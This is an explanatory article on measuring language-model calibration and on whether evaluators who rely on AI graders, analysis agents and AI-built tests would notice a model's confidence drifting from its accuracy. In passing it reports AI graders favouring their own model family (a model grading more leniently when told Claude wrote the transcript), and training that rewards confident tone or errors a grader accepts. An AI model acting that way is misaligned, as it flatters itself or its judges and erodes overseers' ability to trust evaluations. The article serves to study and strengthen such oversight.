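# Can evaluators who rely on AI tell when a model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy?

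## Calibrated confidence and the people who check it

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can indicate how likely each of its answers is to be right. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence. The idea is older than language models. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a small image classifier of an older design had confidence close to its accuracy, while a much deeper and more accurate one was overconfident.

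Calibration matters because people cannot check most of what a model tells them, so they go by how sure it sounds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. The companies, government institutes and academic groups that evaluate models have to check whether that confidence is justified, but they do not always do so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figure in any of them. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

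Evaluators increasingly use AI to check models. If a model's confidence stops matching its accuracy, the AI tools meant to detect the mismatch may have the same fault.

### Where confidence shows

A model's stated confidence is the part a reader sees. Its plainest form is a number, such as "80%", given when the evaluator asks for a probability along with the answer. The model can also express confidence through hedges such as "probably" or by refusing to answer. Token probabilities provide another measure. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate before it picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives a probability for the whole answer, and on a multiple-choice question an evaluator can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Readers normally don't see token probabilities, and many commercial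 providers do not disclose them.

These signals can disagree. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by consistency (how often the model gives the same answer when it answers repeatedly), hedging words, and finally the number the model states. A model's token probabilities can therefore be well calibrated even when the confidence it expresses in its answers is badly calibrated, so anyone who reports a calibration result has to say which signal it concerns.

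Another difficulty with tone is that people hear a hedge as a range of confidence levels. Terranova and colleagues asked ten crowdworkers per language for the lowest and highest confidence an AI's wording might convey. For English, the average range ran from 39% to 61%. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the weakest hedges than most others did, and Japanese speakers heard less in the strongest. If a model kept saying "probably" while its accuracy fell by ten points, the drop could fit within a range that wide, leaving readers no grounds to complain.

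### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and it is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

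A model can be accurate, be well calibrated, or give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones without doing the other two. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right but states 50% confidence every time is accurate, but its confidence is far too low and doesn't help anyone tell which answers are right. One that gets 20 right and states 20% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it is mostly wrong and its confidence doesn't identify the good answers either. A third model might get 20 right, stating 99% for those and 90% for the 80 it gets wrong. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but is far too high overall. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that always states 0% has no calibration error if it is always wrong and the largest possible error if it is always right.

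### Measuring the match

Write $\hat{p}_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p.$$

No finite test can check this at every value of $p$. Evaluators therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the two against each other. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal show overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, which is one reason to want a single number as well. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

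$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
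| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.06, and all of it comes from the most confident group. Readers would expect one in twenty of the 95% answers to be wrong, but three in twenty are, and these are the answers they are least likely to check.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

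$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

A right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. In the example the score is 0.1705, and the 90 confident errors account for almost half of it. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution (how far the groups differ in accuracy) and uncertainty (how mixed the outcomes are overall). For these 1,000 answers, the score is 0.006 for miscalibration plus 0.177 for uncertainty, minus 0.013 for resolution. Because miscalibration makes up less than a twenty-fifth of the total, an evaluator who watched only the Brier score could easily mistake the onset of overconfidence for noise.

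ECE has the opposite weakness. If the model in the example, which is right 77% of the time, stated 77% confidence for every answer, its ECE would drop to zero. Its AUROC would fall from 0.65 to 0.5, because right and wrong answers would have the same confidence, and its Brier score would worsen slightly to 0.177. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Anyone checking for a loss of calibration therefore needs the diagram and more than one metric.

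Measuring accuracy is no substitute for measuring calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward for justified confidence and a penalty for confident errors. Its accuracy rose only from 0.345 to 0.358, while its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Calibration could also worsen with little change in accuracy, and a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would barely show it.

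### Who supplies the verdicts

All these formulas contain $y_i$, which records whether each answer is right. Someone or something other than the model has to decide that, and any mistakes this judge makes carry over into the calibration figure. A program can check multiple-choice answers by comparing letters and code by running tests, but free text needs a reader. Human readers are slow and expensive, and *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives this as the reason for the spread of AI graders, which are language models that decide whether another model's answer is right or acceptable. It also warns that AI graders tend to favour long answers, certain styles, and outputs from their own model family.

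Some well-known calibration figures already depend on an AI grader's verdicts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of very hard academic questions, asks models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and reports high calibration error for every model it covers. OpenAI's o3-mini decided which answers were right. Because the questions have short, precise answers, it mostly had to recognise when two forms of an answer were equivalent, which is much less demanding than grading answers to open-ended questions. There is therefore little reason to doubt the overall finding.

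Of the 600 answers given at 95% confidence, 90 are wrong. If a grader passes 60 of those along with the 510 right answers, it marks 570 of the 600, or 95%, as right, and the measured calibration error is zero. The share of wrong answers that a grader marks as right is its false acceptance rate. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the model will have a high false acceptance rate on the answers where the model is most confident.

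Wrongly rejecting right answers also distorts the assessment of a model's confidence. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) held the answers and confidences fixed and changed only the verdicts. They used exact matching against a list of reference answers to choose ways of adjusting two models' raw confidence. On 141 test answers, the chosen adjustments looked 0.239 Brier points better than raw confidence when exact matching supplied the verdicts, but 0.103 points worse when people supplied them. Exact matching had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers, mostly because their wording wasn't on the list, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so every error made lower confidence look better. On fresh questions, the difference under human verdicts shrank to 0.017, with an interval that includes zero, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. The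 mechanism is certain because it follows from the algebra. A wrong verdict shifts the comparison between two confidence rules in proportion to how far the rules differ on that answer.

A grader's overall error rate is therefore not enough to judge it by. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for AUROC: grading errors unrelated to the confidence signal only add noise, while errors correlated with it skew the ranking of methods. In the same paper, AI graders matched human judgements of 450 answers better than the older word-overlap scores did.

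For at least some of the answers, an evaluator needs an independent label, meaning a verdict reached without the model under test or any AI likely to share its errors. A program that runs code can supply one, and so can a person who doesn't ask the model under test for the answer. Independent labels are not perfect either. In a later part of their study, Feng and colleagues had two annotators separately look up the facts behind 400 answers, and a third had to settle 44 disagreements.

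### Four ways of relying on AI

Grading is the most studied way evaluators rely on AI, and even careful checks on it can miss errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that people find easy, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as grader and then had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 audit the grading. Using a second company's model was a sensible precaution, but the audit covered only answers that the grader had marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. It could not find wrong answers that the grader had marked right, which hide overconfidence by making the model seem more accurate than it is.

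Evaluators also use AI to read the evidence, because tests of AI agents produce more transcripts, or logs of everything an agent did, than people can read. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes producing thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and a case study covering 6,390. The institute has since helped build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's American counterpart, uses AI tools to find cases where a model cheated on a test. An analysis agent is an AI agent that reads transcripts or data and reports what it found, so it determines which few pages a person sees.

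Evaluators also use AI to build their tests. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write the hedged answers that their crowdworkers rated, and checked them both by hand and with help from another OpenAI model. Anthropic went further. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report published with a new model), it disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure and analyse results. The company judged the risk insignificant for that model, but warned that teams may come to accept code changes they do not fully understand.

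Finally, evaluators use AI for advice and explanations. While preparing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic staff gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to internal discussions. They asked it whether the draft was fair. Mythos 5 described the draft as accurate, with reservations about what it left out. Anthropic published this opinion and agreed with its broad conclusions.

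When all four hold at once, evaluators work in an AI-assisted epistemic environment, where most of what they read, search, summarise and discuss has passed through AI. The worry extends beyond evaluators. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, describe AI entering the infrastructure through which whole societies form beliefs, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) considers a future in which people depend completely on AI agents as experts in fields they can largely no longer understand. Evaluators are a smaller group, but they rely on the same AI they have to check.

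It is debatable how close any evaluator has come to this condition. One outside commentary, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, describes most of that card as Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Another, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that graders from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. The September 2026 card partly supports both criticisms, since Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. But the card also shows that Anthropic did not rely on Claude alone. Its experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves, and the card credits outside evaluators with catching recent incidents that internal evaluations had missed.

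### The question

Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 95% confidence and 570 of them are right. After an update, it gives 600 more in the same confident tone, and 510 are right. The evaluator responsible for this model relies on AI. AI graders mark the model's answers, analysis agents read its transcripts, AI helped write the tests, and the evaluator asks an AI to explain any figure that looks odd. Would this evaluator notice the loss of calibration? If so, on what evidence, and after how many answers checked or weeks of use?

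## How a model's confidence separates from its accuracy

A language model produces the words "95% sure", like any others, because training has made them likely at that point. The stated confidence is tied to accuracy only if training rewards a match between the two, and most training rewards something else.

### Training on right answers alone

Developers now teach models mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and an update makes the successful solutions more likely. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so the same answer gets the same reward whether the model adds "95% sure" or "60% sure".

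Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that a range of models were already badly overconfident, with calibration errors above 0.3 on problems from an American school mathematics competition. They then gave one of these models, the small open model Qwen3-8B, further training of this kind and tested it on harder competition problems. The training improved its accuracy, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

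They trace this to the quantity that the training maximises. For a question $x$, it is the total probability that the model $\pi$ gives to right solutions:

$$J = \sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi(y \mid x).$$

The total reaches its maximum of 1 only when wrong solutions have no probability left, so the training pushes the model towards certainty. Spreading the probability over several right solutions scores just as well as putting it all on one, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they claim that the best policy puts everything on a single solution. But their argument only requires that the best policy give wrong solutions no probability. Certainty does no harm on a training question that the model has learned to solve, but it carries over to similar questions, where a small change can make the old answer wrong.

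Two later studies complicate the claim that RLVR worsens overconfidence: *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). Both trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and measured its stated confidence on mathematics and other subjects. The last column below is accuracy plus calibration error, which gives the average stated confidence if nearly all the error is overconfidence.

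| Study | Questions | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Implied confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 59%, 64% | 0.34, 0.32 | 94%, 96% |
| Wang and colleagues | Other | 45%, 44% | 0.47, 0.52 | 92%, 95% |
| Lee and Lee | Mathematics | 56%, 67% | 0.42, 0.32 | 98%, 99% |
| Lee and Lee | Other | 51%, 47% | 0.34, 0.48 | 85%, 95% |

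Training on mathematics narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in that subject, because accuracy could still rise while confidence was already near its maximum. On everything else, accuracy fell while confidence rose. An evaluator who tested only mathematics would have concluded that calibration had improved. After such training, confidence depends on how closely an answer resembles the ones that earned rewards, and outside the training subject that resemblance is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

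### Training on approval

Many tasks have no final answer that a program can check. For these tasks, people, or an AI standing in for them, judge the model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind the judges prefer. A judge who can't verify an answer will rate it partly by how it sounds.

Suppose judges approve 95% of right answers that sound confident and 85% of those that sound hesitant. For wrong answers, the rates are 50% and 30%. A confident tone then wins more approval however likely the model is to be right, so training pushes the model to sound confident every time, and its tone comes to reflect what persuades the judges. More knowledgeable judges would not fully solve this. If they rejected every wrong answer regardless of tone, confident right answers would still win more approval than hesitant ones, so the model would still have no reason to sound hesitant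 when unsure.

Some evidence, most of it old, suggests that approval training harms calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was close to calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before approval training and clearly less calibrated afterward. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that training on human feedback distorts a model's internal probabilities. Stated confidence may be less affected. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared the two in early chatbots and found that Claude 2's stated confidence was better calibrated than its internal probabilities. These results don't show how much of the change came from a preference for confident answers.

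### Tests that reward guessing

On most benchmarks, a right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Developers who use these scores to choose training methods and model versions will end up with models that guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and left 1% unanswered. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left 52% unanswered. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, but only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right, compared with almost half of the newer model's. When a model always guesses, a reader can't treat the fact that it answered as a sign that the answer is right.

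OpenAI's proposed remedy, which The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes, is to penalise wrong answers but not "I don't know". If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, answering pays only when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k},$$

where $p$ is the chance of being right. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

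Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 with a scoring rule that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. The model declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score hardly changed, as would happen if about half of the extra answers were right. The change is worse for a user who takes a plain answer to mean that the model knows, but the net score doesn't reflect this.

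### Unfamiliar questions

Confidence can also drift from accuracy when the questions change but the model doesn't. During training, a model may learn that it usually solves problems that look a certain way, and then state high confidence whenever a problem looks that way. That confidence matches its accuracy only as long as a problem's appearance still predicts its difficulty.

Wang and colleagues report that the accuracy of a model trained for calibration dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, while its average stated confidence dropped by only 9.7%. Their study classes both benchmarks as familiar material, so the mismatch arose without a change of subject. A model that passed its tests could therefore become overconfident later simply because its users started bringing it harder problems.

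### Training for calibration

The obvious remedy is to include confidence in the reward. A method called RLCR does this by subtracting the Brier score. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

When the model's chance of being right is $q$ and its stated confidence is $c$, the expected reward is $2qc - c^2$. This is highest at $c = q$, where it equals $q^2$, so the model is rewarded both for stating its true chance of being right and for being right more often. Guo and colleagues wrote the reward for their calibration training differently, but it is algebraically the same. Before the training, 88.6% of their model's errors came with confidence above 70%, compared with 3.9% afterwards.

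The reward has the right optimum, but ordinary training may not reach it. Ma and colleagues describe a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration during training. When an overconfident model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, an update that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. In their experiments, RLCR improved calibration but noticeably reduced accuracy. Their own method, DCPO, applies one reward to the words of the solution and another to the words that state the confidence. On five mathematics benchmarks, it reduced calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of answer-only training. The conflict may matter less than they suggest, because RLCR was slightly more accurate than answer-only training in Wang and colleagues' tests on mathematics, and less than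 a point behind in Lee and Lee's with the same model.

Wang and colleagues see the main obstacle in the habits a model has before the training starts. They sampled ten answers per question from three small open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward or punish what the model actually produces. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating confidence level $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it and $\bar{u}$ the average reward, then the push on that level is

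$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}).$$

Training gives almost no push toward a confidence level that the model almost never states, however well that level would have scored. If a model states 95% in 99 answers out of 100, the total push across all levels cannot exceed 0.02, on a scale where rewards differ by at most 1. As expected, RLCR training reduced calibration error but did not improve AUROC, because the model had shifted among a few common confidence levels until its average confidence matched its accuracy, without learning to give its wrong answers lower confidence.

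Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model first answers each question 50 times. If it gets 30 right, a success rate of 60%, the examples pair its right answers to that question with a confidence of 80% and its wrong ones with 30%. Each number is halfway between the success rate and the actual result (100% for right, 0% for wrong). The examples cover all levels of confidence equally, so the model learns to state low numbers as well as high ones. Wang and colleagues then ran five kinds of calibration training with and without this preparation. All five trained the model on mathematics, and the unfamiliar benchmarks covered factual questions and general reasoning. Without any of this training, the calibration error was 0.344 on mathematics and 0.469 on the unfamiliar benchmarks.

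| Method | Mathematics | Mathematics, with CalibSFT | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar, with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.480 | 0.174 |

Without the CalibSFT preparation, DCPO was the best of the five on mathematics but the second worst elsewhere, so a good result on the training subject does not reliably predict results on other subjects. CalibSFT helped everywhere, but even the best result on unfamiliar questions left an average gap of 17 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Lee and Lee reached a similar result with a different method. They had the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and penalised confident reasoning that led to a wrong result. On unfamiliar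 questions, their calibration error was 0.17, against 0.22 for RLCR and 0.48 for answer-only training.

Another approach left the model unchanged and trained a separate program to estimate how reliable its answers were. This estimator separated right from wrong answers well on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.83, but on unfamiliar questions its AUROC was 0.57, not much better than chance. An outside tool trained on the same familiar questions as the model can fail on the same unfamiliar ones.

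All these experiments used small open models and questions with checkable answers. The companies with the largest models have mostly not disclosed whether they use anything similar or how well it works.

### What the large commercial models show

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished four-option questions, and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions were of four kinds: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Every model went through the whole set three times. A model that guesses at random and states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

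Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 69% of the questions right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367 with a calibration error of 0.344, although it was newer than several models that did much better. Successive versions of one model can also differ a lot in calibration while having similar accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 74.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 76.0%, but calibration error fell by about half, from 0.141 to 0.069.

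The test is small, and one person wrote all the questions, some of them deliberately odd. The only human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, but one person is too small a sample for a general comparison with people. The results still show that newer models are not automatically better calibrated.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and their published checks on factual accuracy are useful for tracking errors but don't measure calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and counts how often the new model makes any error or repeats the flagged one. Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.1 sorts answers into right, wrong and declined.

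### Three kinds of loss

What an evaluator would notice depends on where the confidence has gone wrong.

Uniform overconfidence is the easiest mismatch to find. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 85% of the time in every subject, any random sample of them will show the gap. Users can also learn to correct for it by reading 95% as 85% in every subject.

A model can be badly overconfident in one domain even when its average accuracy is close to its stated confidence. Suppose that 5% of the answers a model gives with 95% confidence concern drug interactions, and that only half of those are right, while the rest are right 95% of the time. Overall accuracy at that confidence level is then 92.75%, so the gap is 45 points for drug interactions but just over two points overall. Overconfidence in one domain can even cancel out underconfidence in another. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1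 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and word recall but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Adjusting such a model's confidence by the same amount on every answer would improve its calibration in one domain and worsen it in another.

The hardest case to detect is when a model's confidence matches its accuracy in tests but not in use. More test questions don't help, because they resemble the ones the model already handles well. Evaluators could find the problem only by labeling answers given to real users, and those users seldom report whether an answer was right. The conversations users do flag, like those in OpenAI's card, are selected for failure, so evaluators can't use them to calculate an accuracy rate.

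### How many labels detection takes

Assume for now that all the evaluator's labels are correct. The model claims a confidence of $p_0$ and is in fact right with probability $p_1$. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the gap. The usual approximation for the number of labels is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2.$$

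| Claimed | True | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 53 |
| 95% | 90% | 185 |
| 95% | 92.75% | 823 |
| 99% | 98% | 979 |

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%, like that of the updated model with 510 right answers out of 600, takes 53 labels. That is perhaps a few days' work for one person. Detecting a fall half as large takes more than three times as many labels. These figures are for comparing a model's accuracy with its stated confidence. Testing whether a new version is less accurate than the old one on answers given with 95% confidence requires estimating both accuracies from samples, and telling 95% from 90% then takes about 435 labels for each version.

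The third row is the drug-interaction example. An evaluator would need 823 labels to notice that anything was wrong when sampling from all the model's 95% answers, but only five when sampling from the drug answers alone. The difficulty in this case is that the evaluator doesn't know which answers to check.

Checking every domain also takes many labels. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 95% confidence on 50 answers in each of 20 domains. The chance that its accuracy comes out at 88% or lower in at least one domain is about 54%, through bad luck alone. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect in simulated worlds where they could calculate the true probability of every outcome. When they searched subgroups for the largest calibration error, they found a positive error even for the true probabilities. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%,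 the evaluator with 20 domains would need about 333 labels in each, or 6,660 altogether. ConfidenceBench has 50 questions of each kind. Even if a model stated 95% on all 50 and was right 90% of the time, a check of that size would detect the overconfidence less than one time in four, and running the same questions three times adds little.

Miscalibration is hardest to detect in rare, high-stakes domains. Small gaps between confidence and accuracy matter more there. A model that is 99% confident but right 98% of the time makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies, and it takes almost a thousand labeled answers to establish that. The cases are also hard to find. If one question in 1,000 belongs to the domain and three in ten of the answers come with 95% confidence, an evaluator would have to go through about 617,000 answers to collect 185, and would probably use an AI to find them.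 Judging each answer then requires a specialist or a wait for the outcome. Dai and colleagues' simulated cases include a company with a 12.3% chance of defaulting on its debts within a year. A bank assessing a real company like this would wait up to a year to learn whether it defaulted, and a single outcome can't distinguish a 12% risk from a 30% risk. Sometimes evaluators never find out whether a prediction was right, for example because a warning led people to prevent the event.

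The model can change while evaluators are still collecting labels. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) ten weeks later, on 9 November. A domain that yields two confirmed outcomes a week would have supplied about 20 labels in that time, and would need about 21 months to supply 185.

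## When the grader makes the same mistakes as the model

These label counts are based on the assumption that every verdict is correct. When an AI grader supplies the verdicts, its mistakes can hide a loss of calibration or falsely suggest one.

### How wrong verdicts change the accuracy figure

Let $a$ be the share of a model's answers that are right. Suppose the grader accepts a share $T$ of the right answers and a share $F$ of the wrong ones, so that $F$ is its false acceptance rate. The answers it marks as right come from both groups, and the measured accuracy is

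$$\hat{a} = aT + (1-a)F.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this equation from the law of total probability. An evaluator who knew $T$ and $F$ could solve it for $a$, but estimating $T$ and $F$ requires human-labeled answers.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and gets 800 right. The grader accepts all 800, along with 150 of the 200 wrong answers, so the measured accuracy is 95%, the same as the model's confidence. A grader with a false acceptance rate of 10% would have accepted only 20 wrong answers and measured 82%, which would have made the model's overconfidence obvious.

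Smaller gaps are easier to hide. If the grader accepts every right answer, the false acceptance rate that exactly conceals the gap between a stated confidence $c$ and a true accuracy $a$ is

$$F = \frac{c-a}{1-a}.$$

| Stated confidence | True accuracy | False acceptance rate that hides the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 75% |
| 95% | 85% | 67% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 92.75% | 31% |

The last row shows the model that was right on only half of its confident answers about drug interactions. A grader that marks three in ten of the model's wrong answers as correct would make it look calibrated overall. If the evaluator looked only at the drug answers, the grader would have to mark nine in ten of the wrong ones as correct for the model to still look calibrated. That could happen if the grader had learned the same false claims about drugs as the model.

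Rejecting right answers pushes the figure the other way. The total distortion is

$$\hat{a} - a = (1-a)F - a(1-T),$$

so a grader can overstate the accuracy of a weak model and understate that of a strong one. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any above. A perfectly calibrated model that was right on 95% of its most confident answers would score 87% with this grader and look overconfident.

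Evaluators need to know the grader's false acceptance rate at the confidence level they are testing, which can differ from its average over all answers. Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers at 95% confidence and 300 at 50%, and the grader accepts 150 of the first group and 15 of the second. The grader's overall false acceptance rate is 33%, but its rate for the answers given at 95% confidence is 75%.

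### A fall in accuracy looks smaller than it is

Suppose an update lowers a model's accuracy from $a_1$ to $a_2$ while the grader stays the same. Subtracting one measured accuracy from the other gives

$$\hat{a}_1 - \hat{a}_2 = (a_1 - a_2)(T - F).$$

The measured change in accuracy is the true change multiplied by $T - F$. That factor is 0.25 for the grader that accepts all right answers and 75% of wrong ones, so a fall from 95% to 80% appears as a fall from 98.75% to 95%, or 3.75 points. The comparison with stated confidence misleads even more. The model's stated confidence averages 95% before and after the update, so an evaluator would record an improvement from slightly underconfident to perfectly calibrated, when the model had actually gone from perfectly calibrated to badly overconfident.

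The evaluator could still notice the change with enough answers. Distinguishing 95% from 80% takes about 75 answers from each version if the labels are correct, and distinguishing 98.75% from 95% takes about 336. An AI grader can mark thousands of answers cheaply, so needing a larger sample is not much of an obstacle.

More seriously, $T$ and $F$ may change along with the model. If the false acceptance rate were 10% before the update and 77.5% after it, measured accuracy would be 95.5% both times and wouldn't show the fall at all. Training a model on an AI grader's approval could have this effect, because it rewards the errors that the grader accepts.

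Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much $T - F$ can vary between models. Two larger models graded answers to exam questions from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, $T - F$ lay between 0.40 and 0.67. In biology, it was 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, yet the graders' verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Successive versions of one model probably differ less than these two models did, but an evaluator still can't assume that a grader checked on the old version will grade the new one the same way.

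### How many wrong answers graders let through

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write comments on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models grade all the comments. Experts labeled the comments from six of the models. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, but also more than 75% of the invalid ones. If a grader accepted exactly 96% and 75%, a fall in a model's accuracy from 95% to 80% would lower the grader's overall acceptance rate by only about three points.

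Measuring how often a grader agrees with experts, the usual way of vetting one, would not reveal this. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a grader with those rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, while one that approved every comment would agree about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid ones.

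These models are at least a year old, and the task was hard because the grader had to work out what a student's program did and whether the advice would fix it. False acceptance should be much rarer on short-answer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam.

### Tone and authorship

AI graders accept some wrong answers because of how they are written. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) calls graders' known preference for long answers verbosity bias, and their known preference for their own work self-enhancement bias. In one test, repeating the items of a list fooled two of the three graders 91% of the time, but GPT-4 only 9% of the time.

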